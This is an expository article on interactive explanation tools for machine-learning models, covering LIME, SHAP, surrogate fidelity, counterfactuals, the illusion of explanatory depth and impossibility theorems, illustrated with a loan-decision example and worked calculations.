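# Faithfulness and User Misunderstanding in Interactive Explanation Interfaces for AI Models

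## What interactive explanation tools show and how they can mislead

An interactive explanation tool is software that displays how an AI model behaves and lets the user change the details of a case, the set of cases shown, or how the software computes the explanation. These tools come from explainable AI, a field that developed around models too complex for anyone to trace from input to output. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a literature review by Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, divides work in the field into two stages, in which an algorithm generates an explanation and an interface presents it to a user. Things can go wrong at either stage, and interaction adds some new ways to go wrong, but it also lets users check what they see.

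### A loan model on a screen

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide on loans, and a loan officer wants to know why the model turned down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The left side of the officer's screen has sliders for the applicant's income, existing debt, age and years in the current job, with the model's decision underneath. A panel at the top limits the display to a group of past applicants, such as the self-employed. On the right, a bar chart represents the size of each feature's effect by the bar's length, and whether it counts towards approval or refusal by the bar's direction. In this case, income and debt count towards refusal, and years in the job count towards approval.

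The screen is invented, but it closely resembles those in commercial products. Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio* describes a dashboard with filters for subgroups, bars showing the importance of each feature, and a panel where the user alters a case and sees how the prediction changes.

The bank uses a black-box model, which means the officer can see its inputs and outputs, but its workings are hidden or too complex to understand. The bar chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for computing these numbers.

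Many of these charts come from a surrogate, a second, simpler model fitted to reproduce the black-box model's outputs. To build one, the software feeds the black-box model a set of inputs, records the outputs, and fits the surrogate to them. A local surrogate approximates the black-box model around one case, so the software might fit it to a few thousand made-up variations on the refused applicant. A global surrogate approximates the black-box model across all applicants, for instance as a small decision tree that the officer can read as if-then rules.

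Microsoft states that its dashboard computes feature importance by training a global surrogate, an ensemble of decision trees that approximates the original model's predictions, and then applying a version of SHAP to the trees. *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, part of the manual for Driverless AI, similarly describes a surrogate that supplies both the importance chart and the partial dependence plot, a curve of the average prediction as one feature varies. A screen of this sort therefore shows the black-box model's decision under the sliders, next to importance bars computed from a surrogate, and an officer who hasn't read the manual may not know that the two come from different models.

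A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would change the model's prediction. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have offered one at £45,000. Under their definition, every other variable stays constant and the change is ideally as small as possible. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals, because a person may be unable to make the smallest change. A counterfactual describes only the model's behaviour. It does not imply that someone earning £45,000 is more likely to repay, and it can be produced without knowing what causes repayment.

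### Editing, filtering and adjusting

The officer can do three quite different things with this screen, and they carry different risks.

What-if editing means changing an input value by hand, often with a slider, and seeing the real model's new prediction. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool built at Google that lets the user edit a case and rerun the model on it without access to the model's internals. Microsoft's dashboard needs a live computing resource because it also has to rerun the model. The result is therefore true of the model, but it can mislead if the edited case is unrealistic. If the officer sets the age to 21 and the years in the job to 25, the model still returns a decision, but for an applicant who could not exist. This input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model was trained on, so the model's output is less trustworthy.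 Even when the edit is realistic, the result applies to one applicant, and the officer may assume it applies to applicants in general.

A filter limits the display to some cases, features or rules. The average bar for income might be short across all applicants and long among the self-employed, and both charts would be correct. The officer may forget the filter is on, or never think about what it removed. Microsoft's dashboard always shows the name of the current subgroup at the top left, which is a sensible precaution against forgetting the filter. The dashboard also has a slider that sets how many features the chart shows. The slider hides features without changing any computation, and twenty hidden features with short bars can together matter more than the three on view.

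Adjusting the explanation's settings changes the explanation but not the black-box model. The officer might limit a surrogate tree to two levels of questions and see only income and debt, then allow five levels and see years in the job appear, even though the bank's decisions haven't changed. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe another such setting: the user specifies which features may appear in a counterfactual, so an applicant can exclude age because they can't change it. The obvious risk is that users mistake a change in the explanation for a discovery about the model. A less obvious risk is that they keep adjusting the settings until the explanation matches what they already believed.

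Real controls don't always fit within these boundaries. Microsoft's dashboard includes a surrogate tree, trained on the model's errors, that shows where the model tends to be wrong. Choosing a new subgroup filters the data and updates that tree, so a single click changes both the cases and the explanation. Terms also vary. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a list of interactive functions in which the nearest equivalents to these three are "simulate", "filter/focus" and "reconfigure".

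### Unfaithful displays and misread ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the black-box model does. An unfaithful display can give a user a false belief. For example, a chart might give income the longest bar when the model refused a loan applicant because of debt. A user can also misread a faithful display. A loan officer might see a chart that correctly shows age made no difference for one applicant and conclude that the model ignores age for all applicants.

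Researchers can detect an unfaithful display by comparing the surrogate with the model it approximates, but they need to study users to detect misreadings, which can occur even when the surrogate is perfect.

Fidelity is a score for faithfulness, usually measured by how often or how closely a surrogate matches the black-box model on a stated set of inputs. If the surrogate's decision matches the model's on 950 of 1,000 past applications, its fidelity on that set is 95%. But if 100 of the applicants are self-employed and 40 of the 50 mismatches are among them, fidelity is 60% for the self-employed and nearly 99% for everyone else. A filter changes the set of inputs, so it can also change the fidelity.

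Coverage is the share of cases that a surrogate, or one of its rules, applies to. A rule such as "refuse if income is below £32,000 and debt is above £10,000" might match the model's decision in every case where it applies, but apply to only 120 of the 1,000 applications. Its coverage is then 12%, and the officer learns nothing from it about the other 880.

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) relays principles for explanations that people interact with. Explanations should not oversimplify the model's reasoning, leave out anything important, or overwhelm the user. Designers cannot fully reconcile these principles, because a surrogate that avoids overwhelming the user will often oversimplify the reasoning or omit something important. Practitioners seem well aware that they can't judge an explanation's accuracy by looking at it. In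 *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), an interview study, 24 of 26 respondents said that reliable accuracy metrics for explanations were important, and one complained, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!"

Researchers measure users' understanding in two ways. Self-rated understanding is how well users say they understand the model, usually on a numerical scale. Tested understanding is how well they can predict the model's outputs or name the features that drive them. An officer could rate their own understanding six out of seven and then fail to predict the model's decisions on the next five applicants.

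Overreliance is the behavior of following a model's advice when it is wrong. A loan officer overrelies on a model if they follow its advice to turn away a creditworthy applicant because the bars in the explanation looked reasonable. An officer who understood the model perfectly well could make the same mistake because they were in a hurry, so measuring reliance can't replace measuring understanding.

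### The illusion of explanatory depth

People could feel they understood something without being able to show it before any of these tools existed. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people think they understand everyday things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated their understanding of how 48 items work, including zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, with each step causing the next. Next, they tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

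People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of people to think they understand a complex system better than they do, which is exposed when they have to explain it or are tested on it. Other researchers later calculated from two of the studies that the effect was moderate, about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of 0.49). People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta, a pattern that general overconfidence would not obviously produce.

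Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms because they attend to a device's visible parts and neglect the hidden ones, or because they mistake knowing what an object does for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* similarly proposes that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The loan officer, who quickly becomes fluent with the sliders, could make the same mistake, but this is an argument by analogy from devices such as zippers. Settling the question requires experiments on users of AI explanations.

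Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the effect for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. It is less clear why the ratings fall. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked people to explain one thing and then re-rate several, and the ratings also fell for things that nobody had explained. For example, failing to explain a zipper made people less sure that they knew how snow forms. The drop may therefore partly reflect a general loss of confidence rather than, as usually assumed, the discovery of a particular gap in knowledge. Meyers and colleagues also point out that people tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a question than the second, even if nothing happens in between. Two of their three experiments included a comparison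 group that explained nothing, and they still concluded that explaining lowers the ratings.

The standard task compares one self-rating with another, so it doesn't measure how much a person actually knew. Researchers can do better with AI models by asking the user to predict an output and then running the model. The level of understanding they test for should also fit the user's purpose. Sokol and Flach distinguish a structural understanding of how a system operates from a functional one, which is shallower but often sufficient. A loan officer doesn't need to know the model's internal arithmetic, but being wrong about what it will do with the next applicant is a more serious problem.

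### Why researchers want explanations to be interactive

The designer of a static chart chooses which question it answers. The officer's own question may be different, and is likely to be contrastive. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) summarises Tim Miller's influential review of social-science research, which found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, that they select one or two causes out of many, and that explaining is a social exchange. A single chart fits that description badly. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal argued for a practical response, which is to let users follow up an initial explanation by asking for more detail about one group, such as women over 50, or for the smallest change that would alter the output.

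Another argument for interactive tools is that people learn by experimenting. Someone who wonders whether debt would still matter at a higher income can change both values and find out. Wexler and colleagues ran usability studies while developing the What-If Tool and identified testing many hypotheses quickly, with little code, as one of the main needs. Sokol and Flach add that designers who let users steer an explanation don't have to work out in advance what each user already believes.

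People affected by automated decisions also have an interest in what-if editing. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that handing over the algorithm would not be a sufficient explanation, but that it could be appropriate to tell such a person the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The ruling doesn't require sliders, but what-if editing supplies this kind of information.

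*ReasonX* (2026) notes that few explanation methods incorporate interactivity, and Zhang and colleagues report that static explanations still predominate. Much of the case for interactivity rests on what users ask for and how people explain things to each other, neither of which shows that a slider improves users' tested understanding. Research on learning supports a narrower claim. Meyers and colleagues cite studies in which people who explained a topic themselves often learned more than people who read the material twice. Dragging a slider doesn't require that effort, so the benefit of testing hypotheses probably goes to users who commit to a guess before moving it.

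What-if editing lets users check an explanation chart against the model's behaviour, which a static chart alone cannot do. Say the chart gives income the longest bar, but the model still refuses the application when the officer moves the income slider from £20,000 to £80,000. The surrogate behind the chart may be unfaithful, but the two results may also be consistent. The model's score may have risen a long way without reaching the approval threshold, or the bar may measure income's contribution relative to an average applicant rather than the effect of changing this applicant's income alone. Sokol and Flach warn that tools which combine several explanation techniques can present contradictory evidence about the same outcome. To tell whether a contradiction is real, the officer has to know what quantity each part of the screen shows.

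## What the mathematics lets a user infer from an explanation

A long bar for income could support the conclusion that income affected this decision, that a higher income would have helped the applicant, or that the model depends more on income than on debt. Which of these conclusions follow depends on how the bar was calculated. Most of the relevant mathematics uses little more than averages and straight lines, and some of it also applies to sliders.

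### What a local surrogate minimises

LIME explains one prediction with a local surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as whichever surrogate makes this sum smallest:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black-box model, x is the case to explain, and g is a candidate surrogate. In most applications g is linear, so it has one weight per feature, and those weights become the bars on the officer's chart.

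L is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f. The software makes up a set of cases z, runs the black-box model on each, and adds up the squared errors:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The surrogate receives z′, a simplified version of z, such as a list of which words appear in a document. The factor πₓ(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) weights z by its closeness to x, where D is the distance between them and σ is a width that somebody has to choose. A made-up case at distance σ counts about 37% as much as one identical to x, and one at distance 2σ about 2%.

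Ω(g) penalizes complexity, since a surrogate with hundreds of weights would be no easier to read than the original model. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set a hard limit on the number of words by making the penalty infinite above it. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022) notes that penalizing the overall size of the weights turns the procedure into ridge regression, which shrinks weights instead of capping their number.

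A control for the surrogate's complexity changes Ω, and a control for the size of the neighbourhood changes σ. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if f is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the made-up cases and showing the user the estimate.

### One function, two slopes

Take a black-box model with a single input, f(x) = x³ − x, and explain its output at x = 0. To keep the arithmetic short, spread the made-up points evenly between −h and h, weight them equally, and fit a straight line by least squares. (LIME's weights fade with distance, whereas these stop at a hard edge.) Because the points are symmetrical around zero, the slope is the average of x × f(x) divided by the average of x². Over this interval x² averages h²/3 and x⁴ averages h⁴/5, so:

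slope = (h⁴/5 − h²/3) ÷ (h²/3) = 3h²/5 − 1

The table gives the slope and R² for several values of h. R², used here as the fidelity score, is the share of the variation in f's outputs that the line reproduces.

| h | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.40 | 0.64 |
| 5 | +14 | 0.82 |

With h = 0.5, a user would conclude that raising x lowers the output. With h = 2, they would conclude the opposite about the same model. Each line is the best straight-line fit on its own interval but predicts poorly on the other. The narrow line predicts −1.7 at x = 2, where the model's output is 6, and the wide line predicts 0.7 at x = 0.5, where the output is −0.375. A user who can change x only a little needs the narrow slope, while one who can change it a lot may need the wide one.

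The fidelity score gives partial protection. An R² of 0.99 is a good reason to trust the narrow line within its interval. But the lines for h = 1 and h = 2 have similar scores and slopes of opposite sign, and at h ≈ 1.29 the chart would show the feature as having no importance. As h grows further, the score rises again towards 0.84, because f behaves like x³ over wide intervals. A user who adjusted the width to improve the score could therefore end up with a line that fits a wide interval fairly well but misdescribes f near the point being explained.

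A straight-line model doesn't remove the problem, because the usual version of LIME for tabular data also divides each feature into bins, four by default, and fits the surrogate only on whether each made-up case falls in the same bin as the real one. The bar for income is therefore not a slope but a comparison of the applicant's income band with all other incomes, with nearby ones counting most. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that, for linear models, the weights are proportional to the model's true slopes and features the model ignores get weights near zero. However, for f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, where the two features matter equally, a width of 1 produced weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, and a width of 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation altogether. This happens when the made-up cases above and below the applicant's bin cancel out.

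How easily a weight is cancelled depends on the setup. In a different setting, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) finds that no choice of width cancels a weight, but that in one example, using five bins instead of four puts every weight near zero. A weight can also change sign when the case being explained crosses the edge of a bin. On real data, *s-LIME* (2022) describes explanations of a wine classifier that change drastically with the width.

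### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP takes its rule from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to share a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the members and the prediction as the winnings. The software starts with the average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction moves at each step. It then averages over every possible order of revealing them:

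φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, M is the number of features, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. The sum covers every set that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that set comes before i.

Suppose the average score is 50 out of 100. It drops to 40 when the software uses only the applicant's income, to 45 when it uses only the debt, and to 20 when it uses both. Income changes the score by −10 if it is added first and by −25 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, −17.5. The same calculation gives debt a value of −12.5.

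The two values add up to −30, the difference between this applicant's 20 and the average of 50. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature gets zero, and that a feature's value doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They prove that Shapley's rule is the only additive rule that meets all three.

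They also show that SHAP solves LIME's equation with no complexity penalty and a different weighting of the made-up cases. With four features, a combination with one or three present gets twice the weight of a combination with two. The bars on a SHAP chart are therefore also the weights of a linear surrogate, which matches the model exactly in two cases, when all the features are known and when none are.

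If the interface shows every bar, the officer can be sure that the bars add up to the difference between this score and the average score, but can't read a bar as the effect of changing that feature. Even for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the feature's weight multiplied by its difference from the feature's average. Anyone with an average income therefore gets an income bar of zero, however heavily the model relies on income.

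Interactions, where one feature's effect depends on another's value, cause a worse problem. Imagine an approved applicant with a high income and low debt, and compare them with a reference applicant who has neither and scores 0. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Score with high income only | Score with low debt only | Score with both | SHAP value, income | SHAP value, debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
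| Requires both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Requires either | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half a point for each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three models produce the same chart, but if the applicant lost their high income, the score would fall to 0 under the first, stay at 1 under the second and fall to 0.5 under the third. The bars are correct in every case, but they omit the information an applicant worried about losing their job would want.

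### Kumar's objections

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that such problems make SHAP unsuitable as a general measure of importance. Some of its objections concern v(S), the prediction with some features unknown. Most models can't run with missing values, so the software has to fill them in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common ways to do so. The software can use a fixed reference value, as in the table above; draw values from the data without regard to what it knows about the applicant (the interventional method); or draw values only from people who match the applicant on the known features (the conditional method). The last two methods agree only if the features are independent.

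Kumar and colleagues consider neither method satisfactory. The interventional method runs the model on out-of-distribution inputs. For example, if one feature is the ratio of debt to income, the software will change the income but not the ratio, and the model's output for that impossible applicant affects the bars. The conditional method avoids this, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

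Under the conditional method, duplicated information also changes the bars. Suppose neither income nor debt alone shifts the expected score, but together they raise it by 12 points, so each gets 6. If the bank then adds monthly income alongside annual income, and the model still gives every real applicant the same score, the formulas of Kumar and colleagues give debt 8 points and each income feature 2. An officer would see debt overtake income because the bank's data includes income twice.

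Correlated features also make the bars unstable when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining a model on the same data with a different random seed changed which feature SHAP ranked as most important in 68% of 77 public datasets. The SHAP values are correct for each retrained model, so what an officer correctly infers about the current model may not hold for its replacement.

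Other objections to Shapley values apply even when all features are independent. Shapley's rule requires that the values for the sum of two games equal the sum of the values for each. This assumption suits additive models but has little justification elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues show that when a model multiplies independent features centred on zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction. If two features are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5, although adding 1 to the smaller feature would raise the output by 10 and adding 1 to the larger would raise it by 0.1.

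They also give an example with only one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. Someone at x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the SHAP value is +2. If they saw that positive value and knew that their x was above average, they might try to raise x further. But 2 is the highest possible score, and raising x to 2 would lower their score to 1.

Kumar and colleagues accept that SHAP values match intuition for additive models with independent features. Their objections are strongest when people use the values to decide what to change, and weaker when people only want to know how a prediction differs from the average.

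### A test for when to trust SHAP

*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) turns the point about additive models into a practical test. It splits a model's output into a part for each feature alone, a part for each pair, a part for each group of three, and so on. A feature's SHAP value is its own part plus an equal share of the part for each group it belongs to, which is why SHAP values could not distinguish the three models in the table above. The paper proves that SHAP can answer every question about a class of models only if the models in that class have no interactions between features.

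To run the test, a practitioner trains a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and so can't represent an effect that depends on two features together. If it matches the black-box model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, Enouen and Liu consider SHAP generally trustworthy on that dataset. If it falls well short, the black-box model probably relies on interactions that the SHAP bars will obscure.

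In the experiments, some additive models were much less accurate than neural networks. A neural network that predicted hourly demand for shared bikes had a normalised error of 6.59%, against 17.4% for an additive model. Adding a few interactions to the additive model reduced its error to 6.23%. The most important interaction is between the hour and whether it is a working day, since people keep different schedules at weekends. For classifying tree cover, the neural network reached 80.4% accuracy and the additive model 72.4%. A network that identified 200 species of bird from photographs was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 33.2% for an additive version that judged each patch separately.

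A designer could easily run this test before showing users SHAP bars. A failure is a clear warning, although it might only mean that the additive model was trained badly, as Enouen and Liu acknowledge in the bird example. A pass is less conclusive. Two equally accurate models can disagree about individual applicants, so it is better to check whether the additive model reproduces the original model's predictions than to compare their accuracy. Enouen and Liu also prove that some additive models still contain interactions, by their definition, when features are correlated, because the features carry overlapping information. Passing therefore doesn't rule out the kind of confusion that the duplicated income column caused.

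### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer about a model's behaviour near one case from the attribution alone. Their theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some baseline data. "Linear" here means only that, when the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

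The theorem also requires that the feature can vary in an interval around the case and that at least one training example in the baseline data lies outside that interval. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine whatever local behaviour the user is asking about with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose the officer wants to know whether the score rises or falls as income increases from £30,000, and adopts a rule such as "it rises if the bar is positive". In this example, specificity is the probability that the rule gives the answer "rises" when the score does rise, and sensitivity is the probability that it gives the answer "falls" when the score falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any rule based only on the attribution:

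specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the chart and tossed a coin would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. Someone who answered "falls" 90% of the time at random would have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1. With random guessing, the two always add up to 1, and no way of reading the chart can guarantee a higher total, which is what "no better than random guessing" means here. Both probabilities are for the model in the class on which the rule does worst, so the theorem doesn't imply that officers will be wrong about half of the models they encounter.

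The proof is easiest to follow with one feature, where the SHAP value is the score minus the average score. Say the score is 50 at an income of £30,000 and rises as income increases from there. If the average score across all incomes is 40, the SHAP value is +10. If the model gives higher scores to people on very different incomes, so that the average is 60, the SHAP value is −10, even though the model behaves the same way near £30,000. Bilodeau and colleagues can pair any local behaviour with any attribution by adjusting the model far from the applicant.

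The theorem does not cover several situations. For a linear model, an officer who knows the average income can calculate the weight from the bar, unless the applicant's income is exactly average. Users can rely on the gradient, the model's slope at the case itself, to answer questions about sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME because LIME is not complete, though LIME can fail for other reasons. A user may also know more than the attribution shows, for instance that scores never fall as income rises.

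Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases, since a worst-case result might matter little in practice. For a simple family of polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether attributions could identify which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. These results are the best reason to think the theorem matters in practice, though the networks were small and the tests concerned one feature at a time.

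Banks often use decision trees, which don't meet the condition about straight-line pieces because their outputs change in steps. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result that covers them. In the paper's terms, an explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone would have allowed. SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can isolate any set of applicants in tiny regions and give them any scores without changing the bars. This holds even for a sum of one-feature trees, the kind of model that would pass Enouen and Liu's test.

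SHAP becomes informative when tree depth is limited. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight different outputs, so the SHAP bars constrain what the rest of the tree can look like. An if-then rule is informative even for the deepest trees if it matches the model in every case it covers, but not if it allows exceptions. A counterfactual is informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, since that rules out a different decision anywhere closer, but practical search methods rarely guarantee this. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out even a single pattern, so the negative results of Günther and colleagues are more significant than the positive ones. The positive results do suggest that it would help to publish facts about the model, such as its depth or how quickly its output can change, alongside the explanation.

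### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simple way around their own theorem, which is to decide exactly what you want to know and run the model enough times to find out. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by at least 0.01 when one feature increases by up to 0.05, and that the output can't change faster than the feature does. By their formula, each randomly chosen value has a 40% chance of revealing such a change, so testing five values gives about a 92% chance of finding it. There are no false alarms, because a model that doesn't respond to the feature never appears to. An officer can run a similar test by hand with a what-if slider.

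The number of model runs required grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that answering the same question with a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is practical for software but not for a person changing inputs by hand. The calculation also requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, and a yes-or-no loan decision has no such limit because it can flip at a threshold.

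People using sliders usually move one at a time and put it back before trying the next. A model with 10 features, each with 5 possible levels, has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible inputs. An officer who starts from one applicant and tries the 4 other levels of each slider this way sees 40 edited cases plus the original. Those 41 cases are about 0.0004% of the possible inputs.

That figure can exaggerate the problem. Many of the combinations describe people who could not exist. And if the model's score is additive, meaning that features don't interact, 41 cases are enough to work out all the others, because the effect of changing several features is the sum of their separate effects.

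Suppose the bank's model gives a score of 1 to anyone who earns at least £40,000 and owes no more than £10,000, and 0 to everyone else. An applicant earns £30,000 and owes £15,000. The score stays at 0 if the officer only raises the income slider to £80,000, or only lowers the debt slider to zero, but making both changes together raises it to 1. Income and debt are the only features that matter for this applicant, yet an officer who moves one slider at a time could easily conclude that neither does.

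A SHAP chart would do better here. It would give income and debt a value of −0.5 each, measured against a reference applicant who meets both requirements. The officer would then see two large bars next to two sliders that seem to do nothing, and both displays would be correct.

The obvious remedy is to change features in pairs. In the ten-feature model this adds 720 cases, for a total of 761. No officer would run that many, but software can run them in the background. The 761 cases determine the score for every combination, provided no effect depends on three or more features at once.

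## Measurements of how settings and filters change a surrogate's fidelity

Widening the neighbourhood alone reversed the slope of a surrogate for the function x³ − x. Researchers have looked for similar failures in real models, and their fidelity scores depend heavily on which inputs they use to compare the surrogate with the model.

### Testing a local surrogate close to the case

LIME for tabular data draws its made-up cases from a distribution with the same averages and spreads as the whole dataset, rather than from around the applicant, and only afterwards gives more weight to the ones nearby. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argued in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that this lets features that matter everywhere obscure features that matter only near the applicant.

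The first experiment used a toy dataset of 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, learned to tell the crescents apart, and LIME explained its predictions at three points. The forest's boundary runs in a different direction near each point, but the three lines LIME fitted had similar slopes. One sloped upwards where the nearby boundary sloped downwards.

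To measure this, Laugel and colleagues defined local fidelity as how well the surrogate reproduces the forest's classifications of points picked at random from a sphere around the case. The surrogate was already fitted, so changing the sphere's radius changed only the test. On the crescents, LIME scored significantly worse in small spheres than in large ones, although a method meant to explain one case should do better close to that case.

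They repeated the test on four real datasets, including one on credit card defaults. The radius was 5% of the distance from the case to the farthest point in the data. The table gives average AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point from one of the forest's classes above a random point from the other. AUC is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Surrogate centred on the boundary |
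|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The last column is for the method Laugel and colleagues proposed. It searches outwards from the case for the nearest point where the forest's prediction changes, then draws its made-up cases from a sphere around that point. If the sphere were centred on a refused applicant instead, it might contain only refusals, and the surrogate couldn't learn from those what separates refusals from approvals.

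This method beat default LIME by 0.08 to 0.18, and LIME with a tuned width by 0.01 to 0.15. Tuning the width helped a lot on the crescents but hardly at all on the real data, so giving an officer a width slider would probably not have fixed the credit model's explanations. The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of a slider, because Laugel and colleagues tuned the width once per dataset, while an officer could tune it for each applicant. Scores also varied a lot around their averages. On the credit data, default LIME averaged 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so for some customers the surrogate was probably no better than random ranking.

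A more recent experiment, in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), also found that a surrogate scored markedly lower near the explained case than across the full neighbourhood. Most of the made-up cases in the sample were farther away, where the surrogate matched the model more closely, so the average mostly reflected those cases. The paper recommends reporting the fit at the explained case alongside the average. It has separate checks for whether the made-up cases resemble the inputs the explanation is meant to cover and whether the explanation changes when the software samples differently.

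### Making the neighbourhood smaller

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, found that local surrogates became more faithful as the neighbourhood shrank. Their result differs from that of Laugel and colleagues because the methods differed. Laugel and colleagues fitted a surrogate once and shrank the region in which they tested it. Poyiadzi and colleagues drew new points inside each sphere and fitted a new surrogate to them, so the surrogate never had to account for distant cases.

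Their main experiment also used the crescents, but with a neural network as the black-box model. For each radius they fitted 500 surrogates with straight boundaries, each to a fresh sample of 200 points. As the radius grew, the surrogates' average accuracy fell, they differed slightly more from one another, and the coefficient of one of the two features went from negative to positive.

Refitting many times helps to interpret a change of sign. If the sign varies among the 500 surrogates at one radius, the sample is too small to determine it. If the sign is consistent at each radius but differs between a small radius and a large one, the surrogates describe two regions where the model behaves differently, and both descriptions may be true.

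Poyiadzi and colleagues present this as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage. In one toy example, a decision tree with seven leaves matched the black-box model on 92% of points across the full range of the data. In a smaller region, a tree of the same size could match the model at least as well, or a simpler tree could match it equally well. On a real diabetes dataset, surrogates tended to be more accurate and use fewer features when the radius was smaller. However, the explanation then applies to less of the data, and a perfectly accurate surrogate for a tiny region would be of little use.

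They measure coverage by the radius of the sphere, not by the share of real applicants inside it. The same radius might include hundreds of other applicants around a typical applicant but none around an unusual one. They suggest showing users a range of radii instead of one that the software has chosen in advance. They didn't test this on users, and most of their evidence comes from toy data with two features.

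LIME's width setting changes only how much each existing point counts, leaving the points themselves and the test region the same. *s-LIME* shows that with a very small width, almost all the weight falls on the explained case itself and the surrogate has nothing to fit. For a random forest that classifies wines, a width of 0.1 gave every feature a weight of zero. A user who narrowed the width to get a more precise explanation would see an empty chart and might conclude that no feature mattered.

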